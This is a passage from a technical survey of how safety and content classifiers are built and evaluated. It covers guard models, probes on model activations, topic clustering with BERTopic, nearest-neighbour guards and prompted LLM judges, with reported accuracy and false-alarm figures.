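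The simplest variant trains a small classifier on vectors from a frozen model. Llorente-Saguer took internal vectors from 12 small language models, averaged them separately for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its vector and the resulting direction. The average AUC was 0.975. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting the direction to maximise an approximation of AUC raised the average to 0.982.

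SetFit, which *AfriHate* (2025) applied to African languages, sits between this approach and full fine-tuning. It first adjusts an embedding model on a few labelled texts, moving the embeddings of texts with the same label closer together and those of texts with different labels further apart. It then trains a classifier on the new embeddings.

Most guard models write out a verdict based on a fixed list of harms. Google's ShieldGemma outputs only yes or no, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can also output "controversial" when the verdict depends on the policy. Training can use the same cross-entropy loss, applied to the tokens of the verdict. A generative model may fail to give a valid verdict. For example, the smallest model that Edman and colleagues trained, with 0.6 billion parameters, often output something other than yes or no when given a yes-or-no question.

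A ready-made guard model is most reliable for the harms it was trained on. GLiGuard's list has 14 categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and unauthorised medical or legal advice. Only its catch-all category could cover the English test question about a concert tour.

### GLiGuard against larger guard models

GLiGuard is an encoder that takes its tasks and labels as part of the input, with a marker before each label. The vector at each marker reflects both the label and the text, and a small network shared by all labels turns it into a score. The final verdict is "unsafe" if the model classifies the text as unsafe or assigns it a harm category, but a response it recognises as a refusal counts as safe.

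Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on the dataset behind WildGuard, another guard model, with harm categories added by GPT-4.1. They then compared it with six generative guard models on five sets of prompts and four sets of responses. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. Its last column leaves out one of the response sets, SafeRLHF.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Responses | Responses without SafeRLHF |
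|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 89.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 87.7 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 84.6 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

GLiGuard came within two points of the best model on prompts. It ranked second on responses, but that ranking depends on SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and no other model exceeded 70.5. Without that dataset, it falls more than six points behind Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, though it is still level with or ahead of four models at least 23 times its size. The largest model, ShieldGemma, had the lowest averages on both prompts and responses, so size alone explains little of the difference between these models.

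Putting the labels in the input also lets an operator choose which tasks and labels to run. During training, Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the labels and randomly dropped some, so the model learned to work with incomplete lists. They did not test it on labels that were not in its training data, so an operator with an unusual policy would probably need to train it further.

### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

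In 2023, Mozes and colleagues argued that a few dozen labelled examples could be enough to train a classifier. One of their tests used offensive messages that crowd workers had written to get past an existing classifier. The prompt-tuned PaLM model reached an F1 of 0.77 with 80 training examples and 0.91 with 2,000. An earlier BERT classifier, trained on 24,000 examples, had scored 0.67. They concluded that one person could now produce the training data for a small forum's own policy.

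Besides the 80 training examples, Mozes and colleagues used another 500 labelled examples to decide when to stop training. Results depended heavily on the model. T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, scored only 0.18 with 80 examples, partly because it tended to predict the majority class, but it caught up with PaLM at 2,000. Conversations with a chatbot were harder to classify. On two versions of one dataset of such conversations, PaLM scored 0.60 and 0.65 with 80 examples, and 0.68 and 0.70 with 2,000.

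PaLM and T5 are now old models, but later work supports the broader idea. Google's experiments with advertisements, described in the previous section, needed only a few hundred expert labels. In Llorente-Saguer's experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the difference of averages stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, while the optimised direction was still improving at 100.

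For an ordinary encoder, Shubeli and colleagues provide a useful recent curve. They used three English hate-speech datasets, trained BERT on one and then adapted it to another, in all six possible combinations. They also tried an alternative in which Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, first labelled texts from the new dataset. BERT trained on the labels Llama was most confident about, with human labels added afterwards. The figures are average AUC on the new dataset, with randomly chosen texts for human labelling:

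| Human labels from the new dataset | Human labels only | Human labels plus Llama's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

Without Llama's labels, the first 200 labels raised AUC by 0.093, while the last 1,000 raised it by only 0.039. Adding Llama's labels helped a great deal at the start but hardly at all by the end.

Gains beyond a few thousand labels tend to be smaller still. Donald and colleagues trained four models to recognise biased sentences in news articles. Increasing the number of labelled sentences from about 1,500 to about 3,700 changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.5 percentage points, although different groups of annotators had labelled the two sets. Desai, Kewalramani and Mandal (2025) report in *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* that BERT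 remained competitive when trained on only the most informative 75% of their examples.

Edman and colleagues trained a model on far more data, about 650,000 examples. It averaged 70.3 out of 100 over 17 tasks, mostly classification. Separate models, each trained on a single dataset of between 4,000 and 160,000 examples, averaged 68.0. Much of the extra data came from projects that defined hate speech differently, which may be why it helped so little.

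### When the policy changes

Changing a rule normally means labelling new examples and retraining the classifier. Mozes and colleagues give Covid-19 as an example of a new topic that requires new rules. Old labels can suddenly become wrong, and someone has to find the affected texts before retraining.

Testing a classifier on a dataset that defines hate differently roughly simulates a policy change. When Edman and colleagues left a dataset out of training and then tested on it, the average score fell from 70.3 to 56.4. The same model without fine-tuning scored 50.4, so some of what the classifier had learned carried over.

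In some cases the old training hurt performance. In one part of the HatEval dataset, the labels include whether a hateful text has a specific target. The model scored 80.0 on this part when its training included HatEval and 29.3 when it did not, below the untuned model's 33.3. Two other datasets had similar labels, but 85% to 88% of their texts were targeted, compared with 51% in HatEval. Edman and colleagues suspect that the annotation guidelines or text collection methods differed.

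Low-rank and prompt tuning make retraining easier because the developer replaces only a small set of parameters and leaves the main model unchanged. The developer still needs labels that follow the new policy.

### New kinds of text

Donald and colleagues at the University of Galway showed that a good test score can be misleading. They wanted to find sentences about bias in model cards, the documents that describe an AI model's uses and limitations. No suitable dataset existed, so they trained four small models on news articles or on sentences written by ChatGPT. The models were 77% to 81% accurate on news and 91% to 100% on the synthetic sentences.

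They then tested the models on 69 real sentences from model cards. Accuracy was between 52% and 65%. Since 41 of the sentences were labelled "biased", labelling every sentence "biased" would have scored 59%. DistilBERT, which had been perfect on one of the synthetic sets, got 37 right.

To fix this, they fine-tuned the models in stages, first on the news articles, then on the synthetic sentences, and finally on 80% of the real ones. Accuracy rose to between 71% and 93%, but only 14 real sentences were left for testing, so the models got between 10 and 13 right. The most common result, 12 out of 14, is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 96%. It is also unclear whether all the stages were necessary, since RoBERTa did best of all without the news articles, which had made it worse. A model trained only on the real sentences would have been a useful comparison.

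Shubeli and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a few hundred to a few thousand labels from the new source help, though labels from one part of that source may not help on another. They adapted BERT with Llama's labels and 2,000 human labels from HatEval's training data. BERT's AUC was about 0.87 on other texts from the same training data, but 0.66 to 0.68 on HatEval's official test set, where Llama alone achieved 0.76. Certain hashtags and terms occur with hate at different rates in the two sets, so BERT had probably learned associations that did not hold in the test set.

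An operator who trains a classifier on a language model's labels without checking a sample could build a detector that flags far too much. Across three datasets, between 7% and 35% of Llama's high-confidence labels differed from the human ones. On the worst dataset, 99% of these errors were false alarms.

A small drop in AUC can also accompany a large drop in recall when the false-positive rate is kept low. Llorente-Saguer's optimised direction had an AUC of 0.99 on harmful prompts from the same collection as the training examples, and 0.96 on two other collections. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, recall fell from 87% on the first collection to between 60% and 65% on the others.

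### False alarms on harmless text that looks harmful

XSTest is a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts containing words that could trigger a false alarm, such as a question about how to "kill", or stop, a Python process. Llorente-Saguer used these prompts to test several detectors that classify user prompts. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of the harmless prompts, and the table gives the range of recall over three collections of harmful prompts.

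| Detector | Recall, ordinary harmless prompts | Recall, XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 99.7–100% | 97.5–99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 94.4–98.5% | 86.9–92.5% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 80.0–95.4% | 14.5–30.5% |
| Optimised direction, average of 12 models | 59.6–86.7% | 76.9–94.1% |

Keeping ShieldGemma's false alarms on the XSTest prompts down to 1% required a threshold so high that it missed at least two-thirds of the harmful prompts. The exact figures could change with just a few prompts, because 1% of 250 is only two or three. But ShieldGemma's AUC also fell, from about 0.99 to between 0.76 and 0.86, so the weakness is real. WildGuard's performance hardly dropped, which suggests that fine-tuned classifiers can learn to classify these prompts well.

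A detector's results on prompts do not predict how well it judges replies. In Zaratiana and colleagues' tests on XSTest responses, PolyGuard, the best model on prompts, had an F1 of 63, while GLiGuard scored 74, a larger ShieldGemma 83 and WildGuard 95. On prompts, GLiGuard sometimes reacted to crude cues, wrongly flagging the fragment "Her email inbox" as a privacy violation and a question about family gatherings as hate. It also missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories.

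False alarm rates from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that Arbiter, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a rate of 9.05% for a guard that skips the written reasoning, and states that this is lower than Arbiter's rate. The two papers' results for Arbiter are inconsistent unless their tests differed.

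Training a classifier on explanations as well as labels can reduce false alarms. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier trained this way, which in most cases raised fewer false alarms than a version trained on labels alone. Its best F1 score on XSTest was 0.93. Developers can also add harmless examples that resemble problematic ones to the training set, provided they reserve other such examples for testing.

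### Dialect and identity words

Words for ethnic, religious or sexual identities can cause similar errors. If most of the training texts that contain the word "Muslim" are abusive, the classifier can lower its loss by treating the word as a sign of abuse. Harmless posts by or about Muslims will then get higher scores. Annotators can also mistake ordinary expressions in a dialect for insults, and the classifier learns to repeat the error.

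Shubeli and colleagues warn that false alarms may disproportionately silence dialects, reclaimed slurs and discussion of the groups that hate speech targets, but they did not measure this. Edman and colleagues offer indirect evidence from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that includes harmless mentions of identity groups. Their model, fine-tuned only on English, was nearly perfect on the harmless sentences in every language tested. But it did poorly on slurs, so some of that success may come from flagging too few sentences.

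An overall false positive rate can easily hide the problem. Suppose 5% of acceptable texts are in a particular dialect, and a classifier wrongly flags 20% of those but only 4% of the rest. The overall rate is 4.8%, which doesn't show that texts in the dialect are wrongly flagged five times as often as the others. To detect the difference, an operator has to collect enough harmless texts from each group and measure the rates separately. Adding some of these texts to the training set can then weaken the link between the word or dialect and the label.

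Mozes and colleagues point out that a small training set written by one person may contain more unintended bias, because fewer people review the policy, but that its few hundred examples are also much easier to check and correct.

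## Classifiers that judge a text by its topic

A topic-based classifier needs much less labelling than a fine-tuned one, because a person judges whole subjects instead of individual texts. It works only if a text's subject predicts well whether the text breaks the policy. Stowe and colleagues tried the approach on their English-test material after noticing that experts had flagged many texts because of their subject. Some subjects broke the guidelines outright, and others were more likely to lead to unacceptable content.

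The simplest way to detect a text's topic is to search for particular words. A keyword list needs no training data, runs almost instantly, and makes it easy to see which word caused a text to be flagged. *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016), a paper on detecting inappropriate content, describes several early filters based on wording. One, from 1997, fed 47 hand-designed features of a message into a decision tree. It caught about 65% of abusive messages and passed 98% of clean ones. But these filters were designed for short insults, and the paper argues that they cannot detect mature content, which depends more on subject matter. A story about drug dealing might contain none of the words on a keyword list, and a list long enough to catch it would probably catch many news reports too.

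### How BERTopic groups texts

Stowe and colleagues used BERTopic, a free program that sorts unlabeled texts into topics. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) describes the first four steps below. Stowe and colleagues added the last two to turn the topics into a filter.

1. An encoder turns each text into an embedding with hundreds of numbers.
2. A program called UMAP compresses each embedding to a handful of numbers, while trying to keep neighbouring texts together. With hundreds of dimensions, a text's nearest neighbour can be almost as far away as its farthest one, which makes clusters hard to find.
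3. Another program, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups of texts. It treats texts in sparse regions as outliers and leaves them out of every cluster.
4. BERTopic describes each cluster by its most distinctive words.
5. A person reads the descriptions and marks each cluster as restricted or allowed.
6. Each new text gets the label of its nearest cluster.

To find the distinctive words, BERTopic joins all the texts in a cluster into one long document and gives each word t in cluster c a weight:

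W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × ln(1 + A / tf(t))

Here tf(t, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, tf(t) is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. The first factor gives more weight to words that are frequent in the cluster, and the second reduces the weight of words that are frequent across all clusters. The formula adapts TF-IDF, a standard measure of how important a word is to a document, to clusters.

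Suppose a test publisher has 15 passages of 80 words each, and the program groups them into three clusters of five, about illness, travel and office life. Each cluster contains 400 words, so A = 400. The word "hospital" occurs 8 times in the illness cluster and nowhere else, so its weight there is 8 × ln(1 + 400/8), or about 31.5. "Morning" occurs 8 times in every cluster, so its weight in each is 8 × ln(1 + 400/24), or about 23.0. But the formula doesn't fully suppress very common words. If "the" occurs 24 times in each cluster, its weight is about 45.1, higher than that of either other word. Grootendorst notes that users can remove such words from the descriptions while leaving them in the texts that the encoder reads.

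A person who sees "hospital, doctor, fever" marks that cluster as restricted and allows the other two. Four new passages might then be handled like this:

| New passage | Likely nearest cluster | Filter's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient waits for the results of a scan | Illness | Flag | Flag |
| A hotel guest asks for a room on a higher floor | Travel | Pass | Pass |
| A hospital café advertises for a part-time cook | Illness | Flag | Pass |
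| A passenger remembers a fatal train crash | Travel | Pass | Flag |

The classifier wrongly flags the café advertisement, although nobody in it is ill. It misses the train crash passage, which is upsetting but has more in common with the travel passages than with the illness ones.

### Texts, clusters and a person's time

Clustering works without labels but needs several texts on each subject. The BERTopic software requires at least 10 texts per topic by default, and Stowe and colleagues used clusters of at least five. If a restricted subject occurs in 1% of texts, a random sample of 500 will contain five of them on average. A sample of about 900 is needed for a 95% chance of getting at least five, and even then the program may not put them in the same cluster.

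This is a serious constraint for a small project. After setting aside texts for validation and testing, Stowe and colleagues had about 440 left, of which only about 55 were problematic. Those 55 covered a variety of subjects, so few subjects could have formed their own cluster. They also tried clustering the written fairness guidelines instead of the texts, but the resulting filter caught just one of the 24 problematic texts in the validation set, possibly in part because guidelines and test passages are worded very differently.

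Sorting texts by topic saves more human time as the collection grows. If the program sorts 10,000 texts into 100 clusters, a person can read 100 short word lists and check a few sample texts from any cluster that looks doubtful. When the policy changes, the person can relabel the clusters without rerunning the program, unless the new rule treats texts in the same cluster differently.

Operators who already know which subjects they want to restrict can skip the search for clusters. The BERTopic software accepts a list of topic names and a minimum similarity for matching texts to them, set to 0.7 by default. Operators can also train a classifier on texts that people have already sorted. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes a classifier for politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, relationships and sexual content. Crowd workers listed Reddit forums devoted to these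 subjects, and the researchers used posts from those forums as training examples. Posts from all other forums formed a "safe" class. Repeating the process periodically would keep the classifier up to date with the news. The labels are rough, though, since a post about football in a politics forum would count as politics.

### Older topic models as a first step

Latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, is an older topic model that many researchers still use. It treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. It ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

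In *Leveraging Large Language Models and Topic Modeling for Toxicity Classification*, Ehsani Oskouie, Chance and colleagues (2025) used LDA to sort a toxicity classifier's training tweets into three topics, rather than to flag topics directly. They then trained the final layer of an encoder separately on each topic. With BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on tweets, F1 averaged 0.50 over the three topics, compared with 0.46 when it was trained on all the tweets. With HateBERT, the scores were 0.49 and 0.48.

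These gains are too small and inconsistent to recommend the method. Most of the improvement came from one topic, whose tweets may have been easier to classify. When the researchers combined the predictions from five training runs by majority vote, the division into topics made no notable difference. The topics were also hard to interpret. One had "people", "white", "issue" and "race" among its main words, and another had "people", "muslim", "like" and "want". Dividing the tweets into ten topics made the topics easier to understand, but each would have contained too few tweets for training.

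### Comparing a text with labelled neighbours

A nearest-neighbour guard replaces the clusters with a small bank of labelled examples and gives a new text a score based on the examples closest to it. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, use a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts. If dᵢ is the distance from the new text to example i, and yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one, the score is

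s = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ)

where both sums cover only the nearest examples. Suppose the three nearest are an unsafe one at distance 0.2, a safe one at 0.25 and an unsafe one at 0.4. Their weights are 5, 4 and 2.5, so the score is 7.5 / 11.5, or about 0.65.

kNNGuard calculates this score in two ways. One uses ordinary text embeddings, and the other uses internal vectors from several layers of a general language model, giving more weight to layers that separate the two classes well. If one of the two scores is clearly further from 0.5, it decides the result. Otherwise the program blends them. There is no training, so an operator can change the policy by replacing the examples. Processing a new bank of 100 takes about eight seconds.

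Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary from the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, gives results for six kinds of text. F1 was 99% for coding instructions and for code outputs, and 95% for medical prompts. The average over all six was 87.4%, so the other three (general safety, attempts to get a model to break its rules, and attempts to covertly insert new instructions) must have averaged about 77%. The first three tests depend mostly on a text's topic, while the others depend much more on its writer's intent. Mindgard points out that a harmless programming question and a request to run malicious code can use similar language.

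Long texts cause a separate problem. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested the method on harmful content with two small language models. The score based on internal vectors had an average AUC of 0.74 for texts of up to 256 tokens, but only 0.55, barely better than chance, for texts of more than 1,000 tokens. It dropped mainly because the bank contained only short examples, and a model's internal vectors shift as texts get longer. The embedding score did much better on the longer texts, with an AUC of 0.79, although the encoder read only the first 256 tokens. Adding a second bank for longer texts raised the AUC of the combined score from 0.72 to 0.89.

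Ronchetti also scored the first, middle and last parts of the long texts separately. Each part gave an AUC between 0.81 and 0.88, so the harmful subject usually ran through the whole text. A single harmful sentence in a long, otherwise harmless document would be harder to catch, because one vector for the whole document mostly reflects the harmless part. Ronchetti's remedy is to score the text in sections and average the two highest scores.

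### Flagging everything off-topic

The operator of a chatbot with a narrow purpose can describe the one subject it should discuss and flag everything else, without listing restricted subjects. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built a detector like this at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and described it in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. They wanted it to be ready before a chatbot had any users, so they had no real conversations to learn from.

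Instead, they asked GPT-4o to invent instructions for many different chatbots, along with relevant and irrelevant user messages for each. An irrelevant message might ask a healthcare-policy chatbot to write a computer program. They then fine-tuned two small encoders to judge whether a message was relevant to the chatbot's instructions. Because the instructions are part of the input, the same detector can serve a new chatbot without retraining. These are the results on 17,201 held-out synthetic pairs:

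| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder, instructions and message read together | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, instructions and message read separately | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Nearest neighbours, six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Embedding similarity with a fixed threshold | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

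Embedding similarity missed more than half of the off-topic messages. Its AUC was a respectable 0.89, so part of the problem was the threshold. The fine-tuned encoders did much better, but they were trained on the same kind of synthetic data they were tested on. They performed consistently on messages written by other language models, though such messages still differ considerably from those of real users. The Fence detector for off-topic questions was much less accurate on real customer queries than these encoders were on synthetic messages.

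Chua and colleagues also tested their detectors on harmful requests from existing collections, pairing each request with the instructions for a randomly chosen chatbot. The encoder that read instructions and message separately flagged 99% of the requests in one collection, 97% in another and 86% in a third. The other encoder, which had done better on the synthetic data, flagged only 74% to 83%.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the detectors can recognise harm. The detector should flag a request for a cake recipe as well as one for bomb-making instructions, because neither is about healthcare policy. The operator of a narrow chatbot may want this. But a harmful request within the chatbot's subject, such as asking a pharmacy chatbot how to forge a prescription, could easily go undetected. The method is also of little use for a general-purpose chatbot, for which almost nothing is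 off-topic.

### How far topic and harm overlap

A topic filter's accuracy depends on how problematic texts are spread over the topics. Suppose topic c contains n_c texts, a share q_c of which are problematic, and R is the set of restricted topics. If the filter assigns every text to the right topic, then

precision = Σ_{c in R} n_c q_c / Σ_{c in R} n_c

recall = Σ_{c in R} n_c q_c / Σ_{all c} n_c q_c

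Better embeddings can reduce mistakes in assigning topics, but they cannot help when harmless and harmful texts really do share a topic. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) gives figures that show how often this happens. Its LDA model sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments into topics, and human labels show how many comments in each were toxic. Four of the topics were:

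| Typical words | Comments | Share that were toxic | Share of all toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words and insults | 1,294 | 97% | 8% |
| kill, die, Jewish, Islam, Israel | 997 | 34% | 2% |
| person, editor, admin, attack | 13,949 | 13% | 12% |
| god, book, Christian, Jesus | 1,102 | 12% | 1% |

A filter that restricted only the first topic would have a precision of 97% but a recall of 8%. Adding the third topic, which seems to consist mainly of disputes between Wikipedia editors, would raise recall to 20% and cut precision to about 20%. The first topic is swearing, which is hardly a subject because people can swear about anything. Restricting the second topic would block mostly harmless comments, many of them probably about religion or war.

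These percentages are hard to predict from the word lists alone. "Kill", "die" and "Islam" look more alarming than "editor" and "admin", but the editors' topic contained more than five times as many toxic comments. It is therefore worth labelling a few dozen texts from each doubtful cluster before marking the cluster. Using more clusters can help if the harmful texts concern a distinct part of the subject, but each cluster then has fewer texts.

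Some harmful texts have ordinary subjects. *LifeTox* (2023) collected requests for advice and the replies from two Reddit forums, one for life tips and the other for unethical tips. Recognising the dangerous advice requires understanding its consequences, and profanity is a poor guide. A tip on getting a refund might be helpful or fraudulent, and an embedding could easily place both versions close together.

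The same difficulty occurs in company documents. For *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020), annotators looked for sensitive passages in documents from the chemical company Monsanto, including passages about its dealings with regulators. They marked a discussion of reporting to regulators as sensitive, but not an internal report on tumours in rats, even though its heading contained the word "regulatory". They also marked a sentence as evidence of ghostwriting although it did not mention ghostwriting or who would get credit.

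Factual errors are even harder to detect from the topic. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on answers that either agreed with a source passage or made unsupported or contradictory claims. Scores based on text embeddings were near chance at every text length, with AUCs of about 0.46 to 0.56. An answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has nearly the same topic as one that gives the right dose. The internal vectors of a language model that had been told to check the answer did far better on short texts, so the embeddings lacked information that was available elsewhere.

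### Texts that fit no topic, or several

HDBSCAN leaves outliers unassigned when it builds the clusters, but the filter must still classify new texts that resemble none of them. Stowe and colleagues used the single nearest cluster. This always gives an answer, but the nearest cluster may be a poor match, and a new kind of problematic text will pass if that cluster is an allowed one. A safer rule is to set a maximum distance and send any text beyond it to a reviewer. If the model starts generating texts on new subjects, more texts will exceed that distance, which is a sign that the clusters are out of date.

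The problem also affects classifiers with a fixed list of topics. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built detectors that label each token of a reply as a language model writes it, using seven business topics and no "none of these" option. When they inserted jokes and small talk into replies, the detectors labeled most of it as general news. For one detector, precision on general news fell from 84% to 61%. Most of the detectors were less confident about the inserted text than about the rest, so a confidence threshold could have caught much of it. But one design's confidence barely distinguished the two, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.54.

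Labelling each token helps with texts that cover several subjects. Grootendorst acknowledges that BERTopic assumes one topic per text, so a cheerful travel article with one paragraph about a fatal accident may end up in an allowed travel cluster. Splitting the article into paragraphs would help, though a short paragraph can be hard to classify without its context. Mallagundla and Patel's best detectors had an average F1 of about 0.97 over the seven topics, on synthetic conversations that mostly covered more than one topic. They did not measure how accurately the detectors located topic changes in the language model's own replies.

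### When the subject is enough

Topic is a good signal when the policy restricts certain subjects. A bank may not want its chatbot to discuss medicine at all, and an English test may have to avoid serious illness, however tactfully a passage deals with it. In these cases, most flags that would be false alarms under a policy on harm are correct.

Stowe and colleagues' topic filter caught 59% of the test texts that could upset candidates, but only 26% of those that required special knowledge or skills. Upsetting passages tend to share subjects such as illness, while a text on almost any subject can require special knowledge. The unfair question about The Eras Tour and its corrected version are both about going to a concert, so a filter that puts them in the same cluster has to flag both or pass both.

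## Prompting a language model with a written policy and a few examples

A written instruction can express distinctions that a topic filter misses. For example, the publisher of an English test can tell a language model that passages may mention concerts but may not require knowledge of a particular singer. The model can apply that rule immediately, without any training, so prompting is the quickest way to set up a detector. But it works only if the model follows the instructions, and recent tests have found that models often don't.

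### From a prompt to a label

The prompt contains the policy, the text and the answer format. Stowe and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero. They ended their prompts with an instruction to return only "True" if the text broke the rules and only "False" if it did not. A few lines of code can turn that answer into a label.

A one-word answer gives the operator no threshold to adjust. To get a score, the operator can look at the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, give the formula:

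p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.10 and all other tokens a combined 0.60, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. The operator can set a threshold on this score, as with a fine-tuned classifier, but only if the model's provider reveals token probabilities.

Wang and Chang also tried the reverse. They compared how likely the model was to produce the text after an instruction to write something toxic and after an instruction to write something non-toxic. With GPT-2, a model from 2019, neither method did much better than random guessing. The best macro F1 on any of three datasets was 0.60, against 0.50 for chance. Detectors of this kind became practical only with later models.

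### What examples and reasoning add

A zero-shot prompt contains no labelled examples, so its quality depends on the written policy. Stowe and colleagues wrote five such prompts for their test passages. Two used general terms such as bias and toxicity (53 and 191 tokens). Two came from the publisher's fairness guidelines, one as a list of eight rules (197 tokens) and the other as a fuller summary (1,081 tokens). The last (142 tokens) listed things that experts had objected to in the labelled passages, including luxury cruises, health hazards and temperatures in Fahrenheit. It is zero-shot only in a narrow sense, because somebody had to study labelled passages to write it. Other researchers use a codebook, the full instructions for human annotators, as the policy.

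A few-shot prompt also includes some labelled texts. Stowe and colleagues tried prompts with three and with five texts from each class, and gave each text a short explanation of why it did or did not break the guidelines. Examples can show a boundary that is hard to describe, but they make every request longer. If a text and its explanation take 100 tokens, six examples add 600 tokens, more than four times the length of the 142-token prompt.

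Having the model reason in writing before its verdict requires no extra labels, and it adds output tokens instead of input tokens. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this reasoning at the bank Capital One, using the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which has a setting for reasoning effort. The F1 scores are averages over six test sets.

| Reasoning effort | Output tokens per text | Average F1 |
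|---|---|---|
| Low | 199 | 90.5 |
| Medium | 570 | 90.0 |
| High | 1,600 | 82.0 |

Producing eight times as much output made the detector considerably worse. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) suggests a possible explanation. It describes a harmless text for which the model's estimated probability of harm kept rising as it reasoned. Reasoning generally improved AUC in that study, but the models did better without it when the false positive rate had to stay below 1%. Confident false alarms force the operator to raise the threshold, which lets more problematic texts through.

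Many operators need a false positive rate that low. If 1% of texts are problematic, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of only 48%. Reasoning does help with hard cases, though. Kazemi Rad and colleagues separated easy combinations of text and policy from hard ones and found that reasoning raised a small Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points on the hard ones but made little difference on the easy ones.

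### Prompt self-correction

Writing a good prompt by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Stowe and colleagues automated part of this work with a method they call prompt self-correction:

1. Start with a base prompt and draw a small batch of labelled texts at random.
2. Put the first text into the prompt and ask the model for a verdict.
3. If the verdict is correct, go on to the next text.
4. If the model has missed a problem, tell it so and ask it to add or change restrictions to cover the text. If it has raised a false alarm, ask it to remove or revise restrictions so that the text is allowed.
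5. Use the rewritten prompt for the next text. Go through the batch several times if necessary, and stop early if every verdict is correct or the verdicts no longer change.
6. Repeat the process with further batches, and keep the best-scoring prompt from the last one.

The labels affect only the prompt, so the model's weights stay the same. Running the finished detector takes no more compute than running any other prompt of the same length.

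Stowe and colleagues show how the 53-token prompt changed. At first, it required content to be fair to a test taker and ruled out anything that was biased, toxic or unethical, depended on special skills or culture, or involved negative emotion. After one batch, it also ruled out questions about personal financial decisions, but allowed questions about opinions and experiences that did not favour a particular group. After the final batch, it ruled out hobbies that not everyone can take up and questions that assume a certain stage of life, such as retirement planning.

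These additions are more useful to a test publisher than a general warning about bias. But retirement planning looks like a detail from a single passage, and the final version no longer includes the word "toxic". The method has no step to check that a rewrite keeps the earlier rules.

Long runs make such problems worse. GPT-4 tended to add a sentence with a new restriction after a missed problem, and to qualify an existing one after a false alarm. After many corrections, the prompts became unwieldy and contradicted themselves, and performance fell rapidly. A single rewrite that didn't meet the specifications could also ruin a run. Stowe and colleagues therefore advise using only 6 to 20 labelled texts. The method failed completely on the 1,081-token prompt, where GPT-4 either commented on one testing procedure or rewrote everything to suit one passage.

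The limit of 20 rewrites comes from one dataset and one older model, so it is only a rough guide. Newer models can probably handle more before the prompt stops working. Even then, each correction responds to one error and may make previously correct verdicts wrong.

### Testing each new rule

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, address this weakness with LEDGER, a method that leaves the official policy unchanged. A strong model studies the errors on labelled texts and writes a separate list of about ten rules, which goes into the prompt after the policy. A cheaper model then uses this prompt to classify texts.

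Each section of the policy lists exceptions before the rules that define violations, so a post that uses a group's own slang in a friendly way can match an exception before any rule about slurs applies. Each rule also states when it does not apply.

The classifying model has to name the rule behind each verdict. LEDGER can then count how many wrong verdicts each rule corrected and how many correct ones it spoiled. For the list as a whole,

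change in accuracy = (verdicts corrected − verdicts spoiled) / number of texts.

After each round, LEDGER freezes every rule that is right on at least 80% of the texts where the model cites it, provided at least 80% of the changes the rule makes are corrections. LEDGER deletes rules that the model never cites and most of those that do more harm than good. The strong model rewrites the rest, using the texts they got wrong.

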